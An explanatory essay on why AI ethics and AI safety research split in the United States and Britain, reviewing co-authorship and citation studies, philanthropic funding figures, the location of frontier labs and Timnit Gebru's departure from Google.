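# Why AI ethics and AI safety split in the United States and Britain: philanthropy compared with lab location, online subculture, civil-rights tradition and English-language media

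## What the split is and how it has been measured

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy concerned with the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. The AI ethics camp concentrates on present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. The AI safety camp concentrates on loss of control over advanced AI and on other catastrophic risks. Many of its members speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Both fields have older roots, but they took their present form in the mid-2010s, when organisations began using AI systems in practice, as Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recount in *Studying People to Study AI*.

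A typical question in AI ethics is whether a hospital's software refers Black patients for extra care less often than white patients who are just as ill. Researchers present such work at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018. A typical organisation in the field is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after she left Google.

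A typical question in AI safety is whether people could still correct or switch off a system that outperforms them at nearly everything. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Its researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, on the websites of research labs, and on forums such as LessWrong. A typical organisation, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, published an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

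In the United States and Britain, people in AI ethics and AI safety often publish, organise and argue separately. People disagree about why, and about whether the same split happened elsewhere.

### Three layers

The word "split" covers three things that are easily confused. The first is separate literatures, in which members of the two camps write different papers, with different co-authors, for different readers. The second is separate organisations, with their own staff and funders. The third is open hostility, in which people in one camp attack the motives or competence of people in the other.

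An explanation can account for one of these layers but not another. A grant can pay for an institute that would otherwise not exist, so money is a natural candidate for explaining separate organisations. It is a less obvious explanation for insults, since two well-funded institutes can ignore each other. Newspapers that pit people who warn of catastrophe against critics of biased software may well increase hostility, but they hardly determine who writes papers together. Two literatures can also be separate without any quarrel, as those of dentistry and cardiology are.

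The evidence is uneven across the layers of the split. Several teams have counted papers and co-authors, while hostility is documented in quotations and organisations mostly in case histories.

### Who writes papers with whom

The best-known count comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and drew up lists of 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control") and 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing"). They kept papers that matched at least one keyword, then had a language model discard those whose main topic was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

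Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of keywords it matched. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, and only 609 fell in between and counted as mixed. Authors were labelled in the same way, from the combined scores of their papers.

Roytburg and Miller then looked at homophily, the share of collaborations that join people of the same camp. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts, and a small example shows how that happens. Take 100 pairs of co-authors:

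- 47 pairs join two safety researchers.
- 36 pairs join two ethics researchers.
- 17 pairs join one of each.

Out of 100 pairs, 47 are within safety and 36 within ethics, so overall homophily is 83%. Safety researchers take part in 64 pairs, including the 17 that cross camps, and about 73% of those 64 (47) stay inside safety. For ethics, the figure is 36 out of 53, or about 68%. Both figures are below 83% because all 17 cross-camp pairs count against each camp, but only once in the overall figure. If the same people had picked partners without regard to camp, about half of the pairs would still have stayed inside a camp. So 83% is a marked preference, though far from complete separation.

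To keep the network from becoming too sparse, Roytburg and Miller restricted it to the 4,564 authors with two or more papers. Of these, 1,233 were pure safety authors, 1,003 were pure ethics authors, and 2,328 (51%) were mixed. Under the scoring rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot share a paper in this dataset, because it would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Every collaboration between the two camps therefore includes at least one mixed author. The three published percentages agree to the decimal if each mixed author counts towards one camp or the other. On that reading, 83.1% is the share of collaborations between authors who lean the same way. Roytburg and Miller say that over four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused" on one field, which is too strong for a network in which half the authors are mixed.

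Two problems could skew the 51% in opposite directions. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so an ethics researcher could be mislabelled as a mixed author. Co-authors also share some of the papers that determine their labels, which builds some homophily into the method.

Roytburg and Miller's claim about bridges between the camps needs even more care. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of all bridging connections to 5% of papers, and they kept that sentence in the version published in July 2026. However, the underlying table covers authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of such paths. Most co-author networks depend on a few prolific people for their connections,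 and this one would do so with or without a split.

The distances between authors show a similar pattern. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random, so there is a real gap between the groups. Yet only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of safety–safety pairs. A randomly chosen ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. The network looks more like one fairly dense cluster with smaller groups around it than two closed communities.

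### Whether the two fields answer each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set out to examine whether people on each side read and discuss the other side's work, which co-authorship does not show. They assembled 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers, for a total of 3,555. A language model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how far it deals with the other field's positions, and on integration, which is how far it joins the concerns of both fields in one framework. Combining high or low engagement with high or low integration gives four modes.

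| Mode | What the authors do | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's positions alone | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Set the other field's concerns beside their own without debating them | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Face the disagreements and look for shared problems | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field or reject its framing | 1.5% | 0.3% |

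Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. Only 32 papers are openly confrontational, 26 of them from the ethics side. Three quarters of the ethics papers never refer to safety, and 60% of the safety papers never refer to ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't establish refusal because it counts any paper that doesn't discuss those tensions. A paper that proves a theorem about noisy data and never mentions FAccT would count as disengaged. Papers in most specialist fields would score much the same if checked for discussion of a neighbouring field. The counts in the three rare modes are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by hand, agreement was only moderate at first (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and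 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

Their map of topics is more informative about what divides the fields. Sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, which are ways of reading a model's inner workings, turn up largely in safety papers, while participatory design and the lack of any appeal against automated decisions are ethics topics. There is considerable overlap too, above all on transparency, reproducibility and governance:

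- On transparency, ethics researchers ask whether a person who is refused a loan gets an explanation they can act on. Safety researchers want to see inside the model so that they can monitor and control it.
- On reproducibility, both complain about benchmarks that are badly specified or that have leaked into training data.
- On governance, both think existing arrangements are inadequate. Ethics researchers mostly look for ways to assign liability, and safety researchers for ways to keep systems technically reliable and out of the wrong hands.

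Values are a common topic both in work that connects the two fields and in work that sets them against each other. Roughly 30% of bridging papers and 30% of confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning about what AI systems should do, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers. No bridging or confrontational paper deals with robustness against adversarial attack, a staple of technical safety work. Much of the distance between the literatures may therefore come from engineering topics that have no natural counterpart in the other field.

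*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, also examines where the papers appear. Silva used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213. Mainstream machine-learning and language-processing conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers and 65.8% of the ethics papers. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. The two literatures increasingly appear at the same conferences, but their language still differs. Some harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 78% of ethics abstracts, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. Silva acknowledges that the study's definitions produce part of that contrast, since they assign most work on social bias in language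 models to ethics.

Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva counted, only 28 were about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or controlling AI systems that might resist. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. The "safety" that these studies measure at conferences is largely technical work on language models, and many who do it may have no view on human extinction. The safety camp in public debate is smaller and more committed, and much of its writing appears on forums and lab websites that conference data don't cover.

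### The quarrel, and whether there are two sides to it

If only 32 of 3,536 papers are confrontational, the hostility must be elsewhere. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, found plenty of it in the press, in blogs and on social media. Their main example is the open letter of March 2023, which drew more than 30,000 signatures but also sharp criticism from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce the harms of AI. These critics objected that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and ignored the damage the industry was already doing.

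Bristow and colleagues list the grievances on each side. People in the ethics camp accuse the safety camp of assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, of being mostly well-off, highly educated white men who mistake their own concerns for humanity's, and of diverting money and attention from people who are suffering now. Some add that the whole safety agenda descends from eugenics, an argument Silva discusses in 2026. People in the safety camp answer that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments and resort to ridicule, such as calling a large language model "spicy autocorrect". They also dispute that the safety camp has more resources. Prominent figures have sometimes made the dispute worse. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied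 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

Yet Bristow and colleagues argue that the division into two camps is false. The labels fit badly, since concern for future generations is itself an ethical position and biased police software is a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. The camps also want many of the same things, including stronger regulation, and both think that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. Most importantly, opinions about AI vary along many lines at once. For example, someone fits neither stereotype if they believe that AI will soon do most economically useful work, that intelligence can be quantified, and that the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic.

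Journalists and commentators have also counted more than two groups. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published within days of the open letter, described several competing groups in the technology industry. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, written for journalists new to the subject, Justen notes alliances that a two-camp division would not predict, such as Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren taking the same side on an AI bill. Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism.

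The false-binary argument succeeds against the stereotypes but is less effective against the claim that a split exists, because people can hold overlapping opinions and still work in different places with different colleagues. Bristow and colleagues themselves name real differences, chiefly over how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and over whether to put the greatest number of people first or those who are worst off. "Two camps" is a usable simplification for the literatures and organisations, if one remembers how many people stand between them, but a poor description of what everyone worried about AI believes.

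### How much of this is Anglophone

None of the three bibliometric studies breaks down its main results by country. Their data also makes a national comparison hard, because it consists of papers in English, mostly from international conferences. A team in Paris or Beijing submits to NeurIPS in English, so its papers appear in the same dataset as those of a team in Boston. High homophily in such a dataset describes an international research community, and it could be just as high among French authors as among American ones.

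The closest thing to a geographic measure of the split is a survey by Bo and colleagues of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, of whom 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe. But they recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which draws people from both fields, and their European figure does not separate Britain from the continent. The percentages describe only where respondents were located, so they cannot be used to determine where the split is deepest.

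The claim that the split is especially American and British therefore rests on weaker evidence than the claim that it exists. It depends on where the best-known organisations are, on quarrels in English, and on comparisons between a few countries. Researchers could test it far better by using authors' affiliations to compute homophily for each country.

There are five competing explanations for the split. The first is that philanthropic donors, many of them from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, paid for the camps to grow into separate fields. The second is that the camps formed around frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time, which are concentrated around San Francisco and London. The third is that the safety camp came out of the rationalist community, a network that grew around English-language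 blogs and forums such as LessWrong and discussed AI risk early. The fourth is that the ethics camp inherited from American civil-rights law and advocacy the practice of measuring unequal outcomes between protected groups and treating them as a wrong that someone must remedy. The fifth is that English-language media and public opinion turned a difference of emphasis among researchers into a public contest.

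## The case that philanthropic money made the split

AI safety and AI ethics get their money from two groups of donors who rarely fund the same people. AI safety depends on a few donors close to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Another, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI ethics draws on American foundations concerned with civil rights, labour and democracy, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network. According to the argument that money made the split, each group of donors paid for the posts, fellowships and institutes it wanted, mostly in the United States and Britain, and a separate camp formed around each source of funding.

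The bluntest version of this argument comes from Germany, and it covers only AI safety. In *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the liberal Free Democrats, argues that the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically". It attributes the debate to a well-funded network around effective altruism, and names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. It argues that their hundreds of millions of dollars influenced research, public debate and legislation, with the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047 as perhaps the best example. The foundation warns Europeans against unthinkingly importing a debate "dominated mainly by the Anglo-American sphere".

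The essay doesn't break down the money by year or country. It also omits who paid for research on algorithmic bias and data privacy, the subjects it argues should be discussed instead, so it can explain at most how one camp became large. It opens with warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI who were famous long before they joined the safety camp.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also think funding heavily influences the divide. They leave open whether particular funders encourage researchers to attack the other field rather than work with it.

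### How grants could divide a field

The mechanism is easiest to follow through an imaginary graduate who worries about AI but has not yet chosen a problem to work on.

1. Someone has to pay her. A donor worried about extinction offers a fellowship on controlling advanced AI, and a civil-rights foundation offers a post studying biased hiring software. She takes one of them.
2. Her new colleagues made the same choice. They become her co-authors and referees, and some of them later hire her.
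3. She presents her work where they present theirs, so people who took the other offer seldom hear it.
4. By now each group has organisations to keep going. Both want the attention of journalists and legislators, and each has a reason to tell them that the other's problem is a distraction.

This account is appealing because it can explain the split without a deep disagreement at the start. A small difference between two job offers can grow into separate literatures, separate organisations and finally hostility.

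The third step fits ethics researchers better than safety researchers, who have no peer-reviewed conference of their own. Roytburg and Miller still recommend shared research programmes and venues, which would narrow the split only if separate ones keep the fields apart.

If money made the split, three things should follow:

- Money should come before the camps. A donor who arrives after a camp has formed can enlarge it but did not make it.
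- Camps should form where the grants go. A country whose researchers receive little from these donors should have weaker camps, however worried those researchers are.
- The split should weaken where one donor pays both sides, because the recipients then meet at the same events and answer to the same reviewers.

### What each side receives

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown fast. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports that its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including the $352 million it committed in August.

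The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, estimates what the other funders spend. These are its six largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
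| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it adds up the public grants of two whole funds. Many of the bulletin's other figures are guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Still, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the bulletin's total for 2025 and should supply a little over half in 2026. "A few donors" is a fair description, though it becomes less accurate each year. Coefficient Giving no longer depends on one couple alone. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from other donors across all its causes, according to its review of the year.

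The nearest equivalent on the ethics side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar. It has committed $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

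Humanity AI's first pooled grants gave $8 million to twelve organisations, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The AI Now Institute and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute received $500,000 each, and Data & Society leads a $3 million project on how communities can have a say in AI. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is twenty times as large as that round.

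The comparison is rough because the ten foundations also make AI grants separately, and Humanity AI covers the arts and education as well as the concerns of AI ethics. Even so, the philanthropic figures now strongly contradict people in the safety camp who deny having more resources than the ethics camp, as some did in 2023.

The imbalance in funding is also a problem for the argument from money, because the two literatures that Roytburg and Miller counted are almost equal in size. If donors determined the size of each literature, the one with far richer donors should be much larger. Universities and companies pay many of the people who write these papers, and those salaries don't appear in philanthropists' accounts.

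### Where the grants go

Few grant databases record the recipient's country, so national shares have to be estimated from other details. The most useful list is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which names most of the recipients in a $34.33 million round funded by Tallinn. About $1.7 million of that, or 5%, went to recipients identifiable by name or legal form as being outside the United States and Britain. Czech associations received about $950,000, a safety hub in Singapore $336,000 and the University of Toronto $101,000.

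The 5% is a minimum, because American charities often hold money for people elsewhere. The ILINA Program works from Kenya, for example, but its $369,000 goes through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in California. Adding ILINA, SaferAI in France and the Simon Institute in Geneva brings the total to about $2.8 million, or 8%. Britain received a similar amount, with $2.4 million, or 7%, going to four policy groups in London and Oxford. Most of the money in this round went to American organisations, which received nearly all the largest recommendations, including $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project and $1.6 million each for the AI Policy Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

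The database of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides examples of grants rather than shares of total funding. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth $1.56 million to the London Initiative for Safe AI, one of them for a coworking space. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, received a single gift of $6 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy recommended $130,000 for ETH Zürich to build a test of AI agents' ability to carry out attacks, and $212,510 for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales to run a website on AI risk.

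Humanity AI's first grants also went almost entirely to American organisations. Its members fund British universities separately. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, lists $1.6 million for two AI projects at Cambridge since 2025. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation spreads its money more widely, and in 2025 it made 149 grants worth more than $75 million across 13 countries, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). However, some of this money pays for using AI, for instance to advise smallholder farmers, rather than scrutinising it.

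On the continent, 18 funders have pledged €10 million for public-interest work on AI, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The country field in the fund's *Grantee Database* can be misleading. It lists the London-based Ada Lovelace Institute under "Belgium / Europe" because the institute's €80,000 grant pays for work with EU institutions in Brussels.

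These figures fit the prediction that camps form where the grants go, but they would look much the same if the camps had formed first and donors had found most of their applicants in America. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires dates that show whether the grants or the camps came first.

### Whether the money came first

A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including foundings, papers, grants and closures. Its author looked for a primary source for each event, such as an announcement or a tax filing, and recorded the year, the actor, the line of research, any sum of money and a confidence rating. The list includes 79 individual grants totaling $764 million. The genealogy measures research activity by counting preprints that match keywords for each line of research. A separate count of safety papers includes each paper only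 once.

The author's main finding is that money and research attention rarely move together. In two lines of research, the money arrived first:

- In AI governance, annual grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of publications.
- In AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted, Redwood Research received $9.4 million in 2021. It set out a formal research agenda about two years later.

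Elsewhere the researchers were first:

- In interpretability, papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, with only about $1 million in recorded grants. That is 37 times as many papers as the field's average ratio of papers to dollars would predict.
- In the testing of models for dangerous capabilities, specialist organisations opened in 2022 and 2023. The genealogy records no grants until 2024, when governments and others began to supply what soon came to about $97 million.

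For the safety camp as a whole, the dates don't support the strong version of the argument. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and MIRI turned to AI risk in the same year. Open Philanthropy, the first very large donor, appears only in 2015, when it spent $1.2 million on technical safety. In 2017 it spent $43.2 million, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. The ideas and the first institutes therefore came about ten years before the large donations. The genealogy records almost no funding before 2014, but both institutes had staff, so someone was paying them.

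The genealogy is missing more than the early money. It puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at about $305 million, whereas Justen gives more than $530 million since 2016. For 2024, the genealogy lists $28 million for technical safety, whereas Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. The genealogy's conclusion that governments overtook philanthropists in about 2023 doesn't hold up against Coefficient Giving's figures. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025, more than the $335 million in grants that the genealogy records from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026. Many of the government entries are also announced budgets rather than money spent.

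Another weakness of the interpretability result is that much of the work takes place inside companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the genealogy doesn't count their research budgets or venture capital as grants. The ratio of 37 reflects who employs interpretability researchers more than whether research needs money. The author also warns that the keyword counts are noisy and that the number of events in a given year depends partly on how thoroughly that year was searched.

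Most importantly, the genealogy covers only AI safety, so it can show when that field became well funded but not when it split from AI ethics. Justen traces the ethics camp to research on fairness at universities and AI companies in the mid-2010s, and singles out findings from 2016 on racial bias in facial recognition and in tools used for prison sentencing. Humanity AI came years later, so it can't have created that camp. Earlier grants from its member foundations might have, and a dated list of those grants would complete the test.

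### Donors who pay both sides

The third prediction is about donors who fund both camps, and Tallinn is the most interesting case. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate fairness and freedom tracks to its grant rounds, each with its own reviewers. In *S-Process Tracks*, the fund explains that values associated with the political left or right can lose out when reviewers look for consensus. It also presents fairness as both good in itself and a step towards reducing the risks of advanced AI.

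The fairness reviewers had little influence over the 2025 round. The fund had expected them to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but they directed $1.8 million, or 5% of the total. The freedom reviewers had the same target and directed $14 million. More than a third of the fairness money went to three organisations already in the field of AI safety and governance: the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, a clearer example of ethics research, received $170,000.

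One way shared money does bring the camps into contact is through reviewers. Two of the three fairness reviewers in 2025 were Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who later published their study of how to bridge the two fields. But people already interested in bridging the fields are the natural choice for reviewers, so their presence is not evidence that the money changed anyone's mind.

Some foundations on the ethics side also fund safety work. Packard, a member of Humanity AI, has given $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world, according to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Packard and McGovern also joined Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and four AI companies in backing the AI Safety Fund, which has just over $10 million for research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New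 AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

All this is too small and too recent to have had much effect on a split that was already plain in 2023. There is also reason to doubt the prediction itself, because sharing a donor makes camps compete for grants as well as attention. Justen describes open wounds and persistent online attacks within AI safety, between people close to MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and people close to Open Philanthropy. The two sides have not made peace despite sharing a donor in Tallinn, whose 2025 round included $1.6 million for MIRI and $1.0 million for a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy also funds.

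### Whether donors lead or follow

The main objection to the argument from money is that donors fund people and ideas that already exist. Open Philanthropy's history supports this objection. Justen recounts that the organisation was at first sceptical about AI safety and concentrated on global poverty. In 2012 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Over the next few years Karnofsky and others in effective altruism came to take the risk seriously. Open Philanthropy funded work on it only after they were persuaded, and made it an official focus in 2016.

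Defenders of the argument from money reply that many ideas have a few devoted adherents but never become a field. Funders decide which ideas people can be paid to work on, and large funders do more than choose among applicants. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research and considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist. For instance, it approved an initial $10 million grant to the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after their first conversation, to fund an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If the institute succeeds, many of its recruits will be people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

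The objection accounts for the safety camp's origin and the reply for its size, but neither explains why it grew apart from AI ethics. A donor with a large grant budget could support research on extinction and research on biased software in the same institute. Open Philanthropy concentrated on catastrophic risks because effective altruists had come to rank threats to humanity's whole future among the world's most pressing problems. The donors' money paid for salaries and offices for people working on those threats, but the ranking came from the ideas and social circles through which the donors had first encountered AI risk.

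## The case that the split follows the location of frontier labs

Most of the best-known AI safety organisations are in or near San Francisco and London, and so are most of the leading Western AI companies. These companies and their research arms are called frontier labs. The overlap suggests a second explanation for the split, that being near these labs mattered more than donors did. Frontier labs offer safety researchers jobs, colleagues and access to models. They hire ethics researchers too, but ethics findings are more likely to embarrass the companies, and some of these researchers leave in anger. If this explanation is right, the split should be deepest in cities with frontier labs and should have appeared after the labs did.

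### Where the labs are

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists its head office in San Francisco. OpenAI also has its headquarters there and plans to make London its largest research hub outside San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Meta and xAI built their labs about an hour's drive south, in Menlo Park and Palo Alto. Google DeepMind, which trains Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London.

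The main exceptions are Microsoft and Amazon, near Seattle, and a few companies abroad. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

The two hubs are far from equal. London has one headquarters and a growing number of branch offices:

| Developer | Headquarters | Presence in Britain in 2026 |
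|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | London | About 2,000 staff |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | About 200 staff in London, some 30 of them researchers in February |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Roughly 200 staff in London, with space for 800 |

The DeepMind figure comes from City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports that OpenAI's new office will hold 544 people.

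Most of the growth in AI companies' London offices is recent. AI companies of all kinds leased 130,000 square feet there in 2024, 211,000 in 2025 and 565,000 in the first four months of 2026, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* (2026). Business Quarter's *AI companies drive London office demand* (2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 700,000 by the middle of the year. The ethics and safety camps were already quarrelling in 2023, when DeepMind was the only frontier developer with a large research staff in London, so the lab-location explanation for Britain depends mostly on DeepMind.

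An office is also not the same as a research centre. OpenAI has its European headquarters in Dublin, where it is adding 200 jobs and an applied AI lab (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). But its London researchers contribute to its main models.

### How a nearby lab could divide the camps

Lab location affects the split most directly through hiring. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a safety field concentrated in London and the Bay Area, whose members often work, live and socialise with people from the labs. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told the magazine that it was much easier to take someone he already knew. Pay also draws people to the labs, since the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.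 Many researchers also believe they need a job at a lab to study the newest models.

People move in both directions between frontier labs and the funders and nonprofits outside them. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. That November, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* a move to the lab after almost seven years at the funder, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, came from frontier labs.

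Safety researchers also produce work that helps labs sell products. Paul Christiano, an early contributor to LessWrong, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped turn language models into usable chatbots. But an ethics researcher who finds that a product treats Black users worse gives the company a legal and public-relations problem. That difference could lead labs to draw in safety researchers and push away ethics researchers, even if managers respected both equally.

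Governments can reinforce the effect by building institutions around the labs. Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the new remit left out bias. Safety researchers in London could now have public-sector careers testing frontier models, while people in the ethics camp had one more reason to think that the safety camp had influence with the government.

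It is less clear that this depended on distance. Christiano left OpenAI and later became head of safety at the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of a federal department across the country from the labs. Canada, Japan and Singapore set up AI safety institutes although no leading lab had its headquarters there.

A nearby company gives critics something to oppose. Campaigners have protested outside the offices of OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London. Their proximity could increase hostility towards the companies without increasing it between the ethics and safety camps, and a shared opponent might even bring the camps together.

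### Gebru's departure from Google

The clearest example of a lab losing its own ethics critic is Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. Gebru led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and the two had written a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and other colleagues. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from the web and produce fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors.

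According to Gebru, Google then fired her. She had asked who objected to the paper and why, and had written that she would agree a leaving date if Google refused her conditions. She had also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, complaining about how Google treated staff from marginalised groups. A manager replied that Google accepted her resignation immediately, and cited the second email as the reason. Gebru answered that she had not resigned.

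Google said that Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that Gebru had submitted it for review a day before its deadline, and that reviewers needed two weeks. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers in less time, and more than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that her departure had led some employees to question their place at the company, but did not concede that Google had fired her. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

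Justen describes Gebru as "controversially fired", which is Gebru's version of events. But even by Google's account, the dispute began with a paper criticizing a technology Google was developing, and Google chose the day she left.

Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute a year after Google pushed her out, with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and other foundations. Its staff can work from wherever they live, so this leading ethics organisation has no particular base near the labs. Both her removal from Google and the foundations' money contributed to the institute's creation, so it is hard to credit it to either alone.

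Gebru's departure explains less about the split itself. No one from AI safety was involved in the dispute, and the main ethics conference was already two years old. The departure gave ethics researchers a strong reason to distrust corporate labs. It may also have made them distrust the safety researchers who stayed there, but that is harder to show.

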